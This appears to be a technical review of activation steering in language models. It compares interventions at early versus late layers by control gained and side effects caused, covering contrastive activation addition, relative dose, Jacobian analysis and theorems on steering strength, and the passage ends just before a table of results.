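# Steering Early or Late Layers of a Language Model: Control and Side Effects

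## How a language model is steered, and how control and side effects are measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers shape its behaviour mostly through training, and users shape it through what they type. Anyone with access to the model's internals can also steer it, which means changing some of the numbers inside the network while it runs, without changing the trained weights or the prompt. Researchers have used steering to make chat models more or less sycophantic, likely to refuse requests, or prone to making things up. They can make the change early in the network (near the input), in the middle, or late (near the output). Steering usually disturbs other behaviour too, and researchers disagree about whether early or late steering has worse side effects for the same amount of control. They disagree partly because they measure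 control and side effects differently.

### From one token to the next

Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of processing steps, the layers. Llama 2 7B, a model from Meta that many steering experiments use, has 32 of them. When a token enters, the model looks up its embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers in this case. The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps for each token position. Every layer reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back. It does so in two steps: attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on each position separately. In the notation that Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, share with *Selective Steering* (2026), the update at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $i$ is

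$$h_{i,\text{mid}}^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \text{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(\text{Norm}(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)})\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_{i,\text{mid}}^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\text{Norm}(h_{i,\text{mid}}^{(\ell)})\big)$$

"Norm" rescales the vector to a standard size before the layer uses it. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The model draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

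Because layers add to the stream and never replace it, a vector added at layer 10 is still there at the last layer unless later layers write something that cancels it. It also changes the input to every layer after the tenth. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a largely mathematical study, splits the steered logits into the added vector's direct contribution and a remainder that covers all the edit's other effects. An early edit passes through more layers than a late one, which is the basic reason to expect depth to matter.

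### Where an edit can go in

The commonest edit adds a steering vector, a direction that stands for some behaviour, to the residual stream at a chosen layer. The standard recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced. They take a multiple-choice question and run it through the model twice, once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once with the letter that shows its opposite. They record the residual stream at the answer letter both times, and average the difference over many questions:

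$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{i,\ell}^{+} - h_{i,\ell}^{-}\right), \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and a negative $\alpha$ steers the model towards the opposite behaviour. The vector is added at every token position after the user's prompt, and the model continues as usual from the altered state. In one demonstration, a user proposes to eat only dessert. With the sycophancy vector at strength 2, Llama 2 7B generates a reply calling this a great idea, while at strength −2 the reply warns about sugar and calories.

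Directional ablation instead deletes the stream's component along a direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If $\hat d$ is a direction of length 1, the edit is $h' = h - \hat d\,\hat d^{\top} h$. It has no adjustable strength, so, as Vu and Nguyen point out, it can't partially suppress the component.

A logit edit changes the scores of the candidate tokens after the final layer and before the softmax, without changing the layers themselves. FUDGE, PREADD and other decoding methods work this way. Adding a vector after the final layer is similar, since it acts much like an offset to the logits.

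Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider field in *Representation Engineering*. The field covers reading, or finding the direction that represents a concept such as truthfulness or a process such as lying, and control, or changing the model's internal representations along such a direction. Their control operations include adding a vector and projecting one out, so CAA and directional ablation belong to the field, but logit edits do not. They also fine-tune small add-on matrices so that the model produces the altered representations by itself. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), lists loss of performance among the risks and offers a reason. If a network stores more features than its stream has dimensions, their directions must overlap, so a push along one also moves others.

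### The question, stated exactly

A CAA-style edit has two settings, the layer $\ell$ and the strength $\alpha$. Its control, $C(\ell,\alpha)$, is the size of the intended change in behaviour, and $S(\ell,\alpha)$ measures its side effects. For each layer, we want to know the smallest side effects with which an edit can achieve a given amount of control $c$.

$$D_\ell(c) = \min_{\alpha}\,\{\, S(\ell,\alpha) \;:\; C(\ell,\alpha) \ge c \,\}$$

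Depth matters if $D_\ell(c)$ differs systematically between early and late layers. The ranking of layers may also change with $c$, so that one layer is best when $c$ is small and another when $c$ is large.

Two recent experiments come close to computing this. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) looks for the largest behavioural gain that keeps benchmark losses within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, for seven behaviours in four models. But Raj first chooses the layer by its effect on behaviour alone, and uses the benchmarks only to choose the strength. This procedure would reject a layer with a slightly weaker effect before measuring its damage, even if it did much less damage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) plot full curves of side effects against control for each method with an adjustable strength, which is the right approach. But they apply all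 single-layer methods at layer 20 in both of their models. Layer 20 is at a fractional depth (0 at the first layer, 1 at the last) of about 0.8 in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and 0.5 in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42.

### Why equal strengths are not equal interventions

Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 10 to the residual stream at two layers. The stream has length 50 at the earlier layer and 200 at the later one, so the ratio of the vector's length to the stream's is 0.2 at the earlier layer and 0.05 at the later one. Each layer takes a normalised copy of the stream as input, so the vector's effect depends mostly on how far it turns the stream. A vector at right angles to the stream turns it by about 11 degrees at the earlier layer and about 3 degrees at the later one.

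Growth of this order is common. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the length of the stream in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. Vu and Nguyen also report growth with depth in the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families. However, Heimersheim and Turner also found models in which the stream shrinks over some stretches of layers.

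*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple argument for why one would expect the residual stream to grow longer with depth. If each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum after $L$ layers is $L$, so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$. The next layer must then write a vector of about that length to overwrite what is there. Later layers therefore learn to write larger vectors, which lengthens the stream further. Heimersheim and Turner favour a similar explanation, that normalisation makes it hard for a layer to erase old content but easy to outweigh it with larger vectors.

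The remedy is to report a relative dose, the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the stream at that layer. In Raj's version,

$$\eta(\alpha,\ell) = \frac{\lVert \alpha\, v_\ell \rVert}{r_\ell}, \qquad r_\ell = \text{mean length of the unsteered residual stream at layer } \ell$$

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) goes further and scales the addition to each token's stream, trying doses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Neither practice is standard. Researchers usually report strengths in raw units, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026).

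With CAA, the raw units are especially hard to interpret because the vector's length changes from layer to layer. The vector is a difference between two states, and the states get longer with depth. Relative to the state, a strength of 1 could therefore be a larger or smaller change at later layers, and one has to measure to find out which. Panickssery and colleagues equalised vector lengths across behaviours but not across layers. They acknowledge in their limitations section that using the same multiplier at every layer could have skewed which layer came out best.

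Equal relative doses do not have equal effects at different depths. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the amount each layer adds relative to the stream falls sharply near the middle and stays low until the last few layers. A dose of 0.2 is therefore larger, relative to what the layer itself adds, at three-quarters depth than at one-quarter. Raj steered at a fixed dose of 0.20 at seven depths and measured how much behaviours other than the target changed. Their two-choice scores shifted by an average of about 0.036 at fractional depth 0.42 and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six. Relative dose puts the size of the push on a common scale, but the effects of the push still have to be measured.

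### Measures of control

The cheapest measure is a two-choice probability. The model gets a question with two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite, and the experimenter compares their logits $z^+$ and $z^-$:

$$\pi = \frac{e^{z^+}}{e^{z^+} + e^{z^-}}$$

Control is the change in the average of $\pi$ when steering is turned on. This measure is precise and needs no judge, but people don't usually use a chatbot by making it choose between A and B. Other researchers let the model write freely and have a second model grade the text. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of the behaviour an answer shows on a scale from 1 to 10, and Yang and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 2 for how clearly a concept comes through. A third measure uses only the next token. To test a "Paris" vector, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* takes neutral prompts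 and tracks the log-probability of Paris-related tokens minus that of Tokyo-related ones.

These measures can give different results for the same edit. Raj chose layers and strengths by two-choice probability, then had GPT-5.6 Sol grade free text from 0 to 4. For sycophancy, the grades rose as intended, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the grade from 1.86 to about 2.08. The layer that looks best on multiple choice may therefore work poorly when the model writes whole answers.

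*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* predicts, and finds with a judge model, that the probability of a concept appearing in the text follows an S-curve as steering strength rises. The probability changes little at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off. Two layers steered at the same strength may be at different points on their curves, so testing at a single strength can't show whether a layer is weak or needs a higher strength.

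### Measures of side effects

Researchers usually start by measuring benchmark accuracy. Panickssery and colleagues turned MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, into two-choice questions and recorded the average probability of the right answer. It was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with their vectors at strengths of ±1. Raj uses a stricter test, in which an edit passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stays within the budget on each of three benchmarks.

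Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts existing text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used it to test a steering vector for the topic of weddings. Such a vector should improve predictions on its topic without affecting others, and this one lowered perplexity on sentences about weddings and left it about the same on unrelated ones.

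KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities before and after the edit, $p_0$ and $p_\alpha$, over the whole vocabulary:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\alpha) = \sum_k p_0(k)\,\log\frac{p_0(k)}{p_\alpha(k)}$$

The measured change in the model's output should be close to zero on prompts unrelated to the target behaviour. This measurement detects shifts too small to register on a benchmark, but it does not show whether they are harmful. Raj uses it to set up a control, tuning random vectors until they disturb 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector does. The random vectors produced almost none of the intended change, so disruption alone does not explain the gain.

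Other side effects appear only in conversation. Yang and colleagues have a judge grade fluency from 0 to 2 and count how often the steered model refuses a harmless request. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) records how steering one of 67 behaviours, from coding and tutoring to safety, shifts the others.

Whether an edit's side effects seem acceptable can depend on which of these measures is used. Raj's edits at the 3-point budget had all passed the three benchmarks used for selection. On tests outside that set, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points. The GSM8K figure is noisy, with 64 questions per condition and a clear drop in only 14 of 56 conditions, but the average drop is far outside the 3-point budget. Yang and colleagues avoid relying on one test by averaging eleven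 side effects with equal weights, which still requires a judgment about how much lost mathematics accuracy matters relative to needless refusals.

### Comparing layers at matched control

Comparing two layers at the same steering strength can favour the one that does more damage when control is matched. In an invented example, a researcher steers a model at layer A and at layer B, and measures control in points gained on a two-choice test and damage in points lost on a benchmark. At strength 1, layer A gains 20 points and loses 3, while layer B gains 8 and loses 1. B does less damage at this strength, both in total and per point gained (0.125 points lost, against 0.15 at A). But when the researcher raises the strength at B until it also gains 20 points, its loss rises to 5, compared with 3 at A. Dividing damage by gain at strength 1 does not correct for the difference in control, because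 the damage at B then grows fivefold while the gain grows two and a half times.

This matched-control comparison adjusts the steering strengths until both layers produce the same intended change, then compares their side effects. The result applies only to the level of control at which the layers were matched. Someone who wants a gain of only 8 points would have to reduce the steering strength at layer A until its gain is 8, then check whether it still loses more than 1 point. Sometimes the layers can't be matched because one layer's gain levels off before reaching 20 points. Directional ablation has no adjustable strength, so it gives a single measurement for each layer rather than a curve.

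### How the middle became the usual place

Researchers have favored steering near the middle layers since 2023. Turner and colleagues, who built vectors from a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", wrote that the middle layers work best. But when they swept the layers of GPT-2-XL with a vector for weddings, the effect peaked at layer 6 of 48 and declined in later layers. Zou and colleagues could read some concepts most accurately from middle and later layers, but warned that a layer that is good for reading a concept is not necessarily good for controlling it. Panickssery and colleagues then swept every layer of two Llama 2 models at strengths of ±1. They found the largest effect at layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the larger, a little before the midpoint in both.

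Later researchers have kept much of this procedure. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) still picks its layers from a sweep at a single strength of +1. For two of the three models in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, the search covered only layers near the middle. Raj scanned all layers, first at ±1, and then tried strengths up to ±2 around the best layer. The chosen layers are at fractional depths of 0.35 to 0.52 in three of the models and 0.63 to 0.70 in the fourth, Qwen2.5 7B.

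## What the mathematics says about early and late interventions

A vector added after the last layer changes each token's score by nearly the same amount on every prompt. If the vector is added earlier, the remaining layers can change its effect depending on the prompt. Adding a vector earlier could therefore make a model refuse harmful requests without also making it refuse harmless ones, which adding a fixed vector after the last layer can't do. The mathematics explains this difference, but it doesn't establish that early interventions are selective in practice, or which layer is best.

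### A vector added after the last layer

Let $h$ be the final state of the residual stream at one token position and $W$ the unembedding matrix. Without the final normalisation, the logits would be $z = Wh$, and adding $\alpha v$ to the state would give

$$z' = W(h+\alpha v) = z + \alpha W v$$

The edit adds the same list of numbers, $\alpha Wv$, to the logits every time, whatever the prompt. The list has one number for each token in the vocabulary.

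Llama and similar models do normalise the final state, by dividing it by its root-mean-square size $r(h)$. (They also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, but $W$ can absorb those constants.) The steered logits are then

$$z' = \frac{r(h)}{r(h+\alpha v)}\, z \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{r(h+\alpha v)}\, W v$$

The edit multiplies the original logits by a common factor and adds a multiple of $Wv$ that depends somewhat on the length of the final state. For a vector one-fifth as long as the state and at right angles to it, the common factor is 0.98. At moderate strengths, a constant offset to the logits is therefore a good approximation of the edit, as long as the final state has a similar length on different prompts.

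### Why a constant offset cannot be selective

In an invented example, a model complies or refuses depending on which of two tokens it produces first. On a harmful prompt, the logits are 2 for complying and 1 for refusing. On a harmless prompt, they are 4 and 0. The softmax gives refusal probabilities of 27% and 2%. Adding 2 to the refusal logit on both prompts with a last-layer edit raises the refusal probability to 73% on the harmful prompt and 12% on the harmless one.

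The harmless prompt seems to have got off lightly, with a rise of 10 percentage points against 46. But that is only because its refusal probability started near zero, where the softmax is flat. The odds of refusing rose by the same factor on both prompts, $e^2 \approx 7.4$. If the offset is 4 instead of 2, refusal reaches 95% on the harmful prompt and 50% on the harmless one. For any offset $b$,

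$$\log\frac{p_{\text{harmful}}}{1-p_{\text{harmful}}} = b - 1, \qquad \log\frac{p_{\text{harmless}}}{1-p_{\text{harmless}}} = b - 4$$

where $p$ is the probability of refusing. The two log-odds always differ by 3, so the refusal rate on one prompt fixes the rate on the other. No constant offset gets 95% refusal on the harmful prompt and leaves the harmless one at 2%. A decoding method that recalculates its offset for each prompt escapes this limit.

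To get that result, an earlier edit would have to raise the refusal logit, relative to the complying one, by 4 on the harmful prompt and by 0 on the harmless one. A single unit in a later MLP could produce this difference. Suppose the unit's output is $\max(0,\, u + q - 0.5)$, where $u$ is the size of the edit and $q$ is 1 if earlier layers have marked the prompt as harmful and 0 otherwise. Each unit of output adds 8 to the refusal logit. Without steering, the output is 0.5 on the harmful prompt, which the logit of 1 already includes, and 0 on the harmless one. At $u = 0.5$, the output rises to 1 on the harmful prompt and stays at 0 on the harmless one. The model then refuses the harmful prompt 95% of the time and the harmless one 2% of the time.

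This selectivity depends on the edit's strength and position. At $u = 1$ the unit also becomes active on the harmless prompt, where refusal jumps to 50%. The edit must also enter the stream before the layer that combines it with the information about harm. Moving it even earlier gains nothing from this unit and exposes the vector to more layers that might respond to it in unwanted ways. So the example gives a reason to steer before some point in the network, but not as early as possible. A unit with the opposite wiring, active only on harmless prompts, would make the early edit worse than the constant offset.

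### The paths from an earlier edit to the output

An earlier edit reaches the output both directly, through the skip connections (the additions that carry the stream past each layer), and through its effects on later layers. For a small edit, one can estimate both contributions with a first-order approximation, which keeps only the part of the effect that is proportional to the edit's size. The Jacobian $J_\ell(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the final state with respect to the state entering layer $\ell$, on prompt $x$. Leaving the final normalisation aside,

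$$\Delta z \approx \alpha\, W J_\ell(x)\, v, \qquad J_\ell(x) = \big(I + A_L(x)\big)\cdots\big(I + A_{\ell+1}(x)\big)\big(I + A_\ell(x)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the skip connection, and $A_k(x)$ describes how the output of layer $k$ responds to a small change in its input. With two layers left, multiplying out gives $I + A_{L-1} + A_L + A_L A_{L-1}$. These terms are the direct path, a path through each layer alone, and a path through both. Halfway through a 32-layer model, 16 layers remain and the product has 65,536 terms, only one of which is the direct path. After the last layer, no factors remain, so $J = I$ and the formula reduces to the constant offset.

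The product covers one token position, but an edit at an earlier layer also affects later positions. In every attention step, each position computes a key, which helps determine how much later positions attend to it, and a value, which is the content they take from it. An edit at layer 10 changes the keys and values in all the layers after it, and the model stores these and reuses them for each new token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, therefore follows a perturbation at one position to the final states at that position and every later one. No attention step follows the last layer, so an edit to its output can influence later text only by changing which token the model samples. CAA adds its vector at every position after the prompt, so when it edits an earlier layer, the altered keys and values accumulate as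 the answer gets longer.

### How much the response varies with the prompt

The Jacobian splits into its average over many prompts, $\bar J_\ell$, and each prompt's deviation from that average:

$$\Delta z \approx \alpha\, W \bar J_\ell\, v \;+\; \alpha\, W\big(J_\ell(x) - \bar J_\ell\big) v$$

The average part is another constant offset and has the same limits. To first order, only the deviation from the average can make an edit selective. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the averaged matrix, computed over a thousand prompts, to find which words an internal state disposes the model to produce. The study averages because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to mention a concept with how the model is using that concept in that context. In roughly the first third of the network, the words this method finds are mostly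 noise. This suggests that a direction in the earliest layers has little consistent effect on particular words, although it may have strong effects on individual prompts.

To measure how much a layer's response varies across inputs, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, computed the Jacobian of each layer of Gemma-2-2B on 50 inputs. For each layer, they scored every pair of Jacobians from 0 to 1 by how closely their strongest directions matched. On unrelated inputs, the similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers and lower in the middle. Even on inputs about the same concept, it was only around 0.5 in the middle. The response therefore depends most on the prompt in the middle layers, and only edits made at or before those layers pass through them. This fits the idea that earlier edits have more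 scope for selectivity. However, the scores compare single layers rather than the whole path to the output, and a given steering vector may lie outside the strongest directions.

An edit inside the network can also act much like a constant shift. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers from a persona such as a psychopath or a narcissist, and steered it towards the same persona with CAA vectors. They modelled the log-odds of a persona-matching answer as the sum of a starting value, the examples' contribution, and a steering contribution that doesn't depend on the input. Across five personas, the formula's predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98.

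Unlike a last-layer offset, this shift can favour "Yes" on some questions and "No" on others. The questions ask whether the model would say a certain statement, and "Yes" matches the persona on half of them and "No" on the other half. An offset that favours "Yes" would help on one half and hurt on the other. The vectors that Bigelow and colleagues used made the persona-matching answer more likely overall, so later layers must have converted the shift into "Yes" or "No" depending on the question. An edit inside the network can therefore have a uniform effect on a behaviour even when its effect on tokens varies with the prompt. For behaviours that can't be reduced to a preference for certain words, this is a stronger argument for steering before the last layer than the refusal example, because it rests on measured behaviour.

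### What happens as the strength increases

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves several theorems about steering strength in a model much simpler than a transformer. The vocabulary is split into non-overlapping groups of tokens, one for each concept, such as lowercase, uppercase and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens of only one concept, and a next token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other concept. The model has one freely trained vector $h_j$ for each context and computes the logits as $Wh_j$. The analysis assumes that the trained model's probabilities exactly match those in the data. The steering vector $v$ is the average $h_j$ over contexts of the target concept minus the average over other contexts.

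The steered logits are $W(h_j + \alpha v)$, which is exactly the last-layer edit without the normalisation. Most of the results follow from a short calculation. Let $M(t)$ be the average log-probability of token $t$ after the target contexts minus its average after the others. With perfect training, $Wv$ equals $M$ up to a constant that the softmax cancels, so after a context $c$

$$p_\alpha(t \mid c) \propto p(t \mid c)\, e^{\alpha M(t)}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(t \mid c) = M(t) - \mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]$$

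where $\mathbb{E}_\alpha[M]$ is the average of $M$ under the steered probabilities. A token becomes more likely while its $M$ is above that average and less likely once the average has overtaken it. The average itself keeps rising, because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high $M$. In an invented example, a model steered towards joy chooses between "ecstatic" ($M = 2$), "glad" ($M = 1$) and "tired" ($M = 0$):

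| Strength | ecstatic | glad | tired | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 26% | 51% | 49% |
| 2 | 59% | 24% | 17% | 83% |
| 3 | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |

As steering strength increases, the probability of "glad" rises and then falls, even though the word belongs to the target concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that most tokens behave this way and that tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep rising. The total probability of the target concept's tokens never falls and follows an S-curve. Steering is therefore useful at strengths where the target concept is already common but the model has not yet collapsed onto one or two words.

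Another theorem concerns damage, which it measures by cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. Near zero strength,

$$\Delta\text{CE}(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j \operatorname{Var}_j(M) + o(\alpha^2)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\operatorname{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the next tokens in that context. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of the cross-entropy, where the curve is flat. The shift in log-odds is proportional to $\alpha$, so halving a small strength halves the shift but cuts the damage to a quarter.

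The simplified model has no layers, so its theorems do not rank early and late edits. But the quadratic argument extends to a real network if its predictions match the data well. Let $V_\ell$ be the variance, averaged over ordinary text, of the logit changes that one unit of steering at layer $\ell$ produces, and let $s_\ell$ be the control gained per unit of strength. Reaching a small amount of control $c$ takes a strength of $c/s_\ell$, so the smallest damage at matched control is about

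$$D_\ell(c) \approx \frac{c^2}{2}\cdot\frac{V_\ell}{s_\ell^2}$$

Doubling the length of the vector at one layer multiplies both $V_\ell$ and $s_\ell^2$ by four, so the result doesn't depend on the units of strength. For small edits, the best layer is the one that moves the target behaviour most for a given disturbance to ordinary predictions. An early edit could do well if later layers respond to it mainly where it is relevant, and badly if it disrupts many unrelated computations. The formula doesn't determine which of these happens, so $V_\ell$ and $s_\ell$ have to be measured.

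*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that in an actual transformer steered at all positions, the logits approach $W\,\text{Norm}(v)$ as the strength $\alpha$ grows, whichever layer receives the steering vector $v$. Each layer normalises its input, so the amount it adds to the residual stream stays bounded while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. Eventually $\alpha v$ dominates the residual stream, so the output no longer depends on the prompt and an edit at an earlier layer loses any selectivity it had.

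### How well the predictions hold in real models

The experiments in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* cover eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and twelve concepts, including evil, joy, lying and medicine. The rise and fall of token probabilities appeared at all depths. Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, was U-shaped around a steering strength of zero and levelled off at large strengths, as the theorems predict. The S-curve was less reliable, though still "more often true than false". Curves for lying were messier than those for joy, and some irregularities came from the judge, which at first counted words like "cold" and "sad" as evil.

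Most of the discrepancies came from early layers, where the tokens that became more likely or dominated at high strength were less often related to the concept, and the S-curves fit less well. At the final layer, the tokens that dominated were generally those with the most extreme $M$, as in the simplified model. This pattern is expected, because the theorems describe an edit to the last layer. The discrepancies at early layers show only that a theory without intermediate computation describes early steering poorly, not that early steering is more harmful.

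In the limit of high strength, the top tokens come from applying the unembedding directly to the steering vector. This may explain why early vectors promote unrelated words, since early layers may not store a concept in a form that the unembedding can read. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used this idea to build a test that needs no training, which applies the unembedding to the states at each layer and measures how well the concept shows up. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five models, the highest score over the layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how well steering worked. For choosing the layer, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.92. In Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering towards a named entity redirected the text at the recommended layer but had no effect at the middle layer.

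These correlations are consistent with the direct path playing a large role, but they do not isolate its effect, because a concept may become readable at the same depth at which later layers start to use it. The test is also better suited to concepts that correspond to particular words than to a disposition such as honesty.

### When the best layer depends on the input

So far the layer has been fixed for all prompts, but if the Jacobian varies with the prompt, the best layer may vary too. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, prove that it can, using a model with only four tokens. Layer 1 assigns each token a two-dimensional vector. Layer 2 multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative values to zero, and layer 3 computes the logits. With suitable weights, the best layers for steering the four tokens are 1, 2, 1 and 2. Setting negative values to zero allows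 this difference because it can erase a change made at layer 1 for one token but not for another.

They then looked for the same effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using CAA on multiple-choice questions about 13 behaviours. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the difference in log-probability between the two answers. They call the slope of this line steerability, and it is a measured counterpart of the first-order effect. Compared with the best fixed layer, using the best layer for each question raised the average slope by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The best layer for a question could be early, middle or late, and was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

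Those gains are an upper limit because they come from trying every layer on the question being tested. For practical use, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the prompt which layer to steer. With CAA, it raised steerability from 1.26 to 1.50 (19%) in the Llama model and from 1.49 to 1.68 (12%) in the Qwen model. The share of questions that steering moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85% in Llama and from 83% to 85% in Qwen. The gains held when the researchers added text to the prompts to encourage or discourage the behaviour, and in Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model.

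Adapting the vector to the prompt at a fixed layer helped more than adapting the layer. Adapting the vector alone raised steerability to 2.10 in the Llama model and 1.89 in the Qwen model, and choosing the layer as well raised it to 2.36 and 2.07. Much of the apparent difference between layers may therefore be a mismatch between an average vector and a particular prompt. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) starts from the same problem, that one vector for one concept works on one sample and fails on the next.

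Steerability measures control per unit of raw strength, using the same multipliers at every layer without adjusting for relative dose. Gadgil and colleagues checked the quality of free text, and GPT-5.5 gave average scores above 4.5 out of 5 for fluency, repetition and coherence, about the same as without steering. But this check compares the learned layer choice with no steering, so it doesn't test whether choosing a layer for each prompt does less damage than using a fixed layer at the same level of control.

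### Where the linear picture fails

If an edit's effects were linear, doubling a vector would double its effect on every logit, and adding two vectors would add their effects. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed vectors that violate both expectations. He trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, one at each of four strengths. One of these tasks is writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third.

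The theorems about strength could explain a small part of the first result. As strength increases, a token's probability can rise and then fall as a token with a higher $M$ replaces it, as happens to "glad" in the table. But four behaviours could rise and fall in turn this way only if they competed for the same next tokens. The result for the sum is harder to reconcile with the first-order account, because $J_\ell(x)(v_1 + v_2)$ always equals $J_\ell(x)v_1 + J_\ell(x)v_2$. Hewitt's steering strengths must lie outside the range where the approximation holds.

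Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely, while CAA vectors are simple averages of states that occur naturally, so his results may not apply to them. He replies that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better and preserve quality better. He accepts that some directions may still behave linearly. His experiments prove that a vector can have one effect at low strength and an unrelated one at high strength, but they don't show how often CAA vectors do so. Bigelow and colleagues obtained a close fit with a constant shift in log-odds, which suggests that, for some behaviours, CAA vectors remain close to linear over a useful range.

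Local linearity is also a weaker claim than the one Hewitt attacks. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) rewrites a network as an almost exactly linear map for one given input, by freezing its nonlinear parts at the values they take there. Steering changes those values, so the frozen map need not predict the steered output. As *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes, the terms that a first-order formula leaves out grow with the square of the edit. Skifstad and colleagues write the error at layer $k$ as

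$$\lVert r_k(\delta)\rVert \le \tfrac{1}{2} L_k \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

where $\delta$ is the deviation from the state at which they computed the Jacobian and $L_k$ measures how strongly the layer curves. An early edit collects such an error at every later layer, and the layers after that carry the error forward and may amplify it.

The approximation is still good enough to design edits with. Skifstad and colleagues used precomputed Jacobians to calculate a correction at every layer, after measuring the actual state there. In Gemma-2-2B, this cut toxic continuations from 4.2% to 0.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell by only about one point, but the perplexity of the generated text rose from 8.95 to 12.26. Because their method corrects its own errors at each layer, its success is weak evidence of how well a single uncorrected push near the input would work.

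The result for the last layer doesn't depend on the first-order approximation. Because the unembedding is a matrix, increasing the strength of a last-layer edit can reverse the ranking of two tokens at most once, even with the normalisation included. Earlier edits can reverse it more than once. The first-order formula describes these edits at small strengths, and one can test how far it extends by doubling the strength and checking whether the change in log-odds also doubles. The range is probably shorter for early layers, because more nonlinear computation follows. Side effects measured at low strength therefore predict those at high strength less reliably for early edits than for late ones.

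## What happens to a steering vector between the steered layer and the output

Finding out whether later layers refine or distort an early edit takes experiments as well as mathematics. The most direct experiments steer a model at one layer and record how its residual stream differs from the unsteered stream at each later layer.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) compared layers using vectors trained for mathematical reasoning. In each run they added one vector after one layer, froze the rest of the model, and used reinforcement learning to adjust the vector so that the model solved more problems. Training sets both the vector's direction and its length, so the comparison doesn't depend on using the same steering strength at every layer. It also makes a low score at some layer less likely to come from a badly chosen vector. The score estimates the most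 that a fixed vector can do at that layer, but only for accuracy in mathematics.

They repeated this for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives the average percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. In the "sampled" columns, the model draws each token from its probabilities, as it did in training. In the "greedy" columns, it always takes the most likely token.

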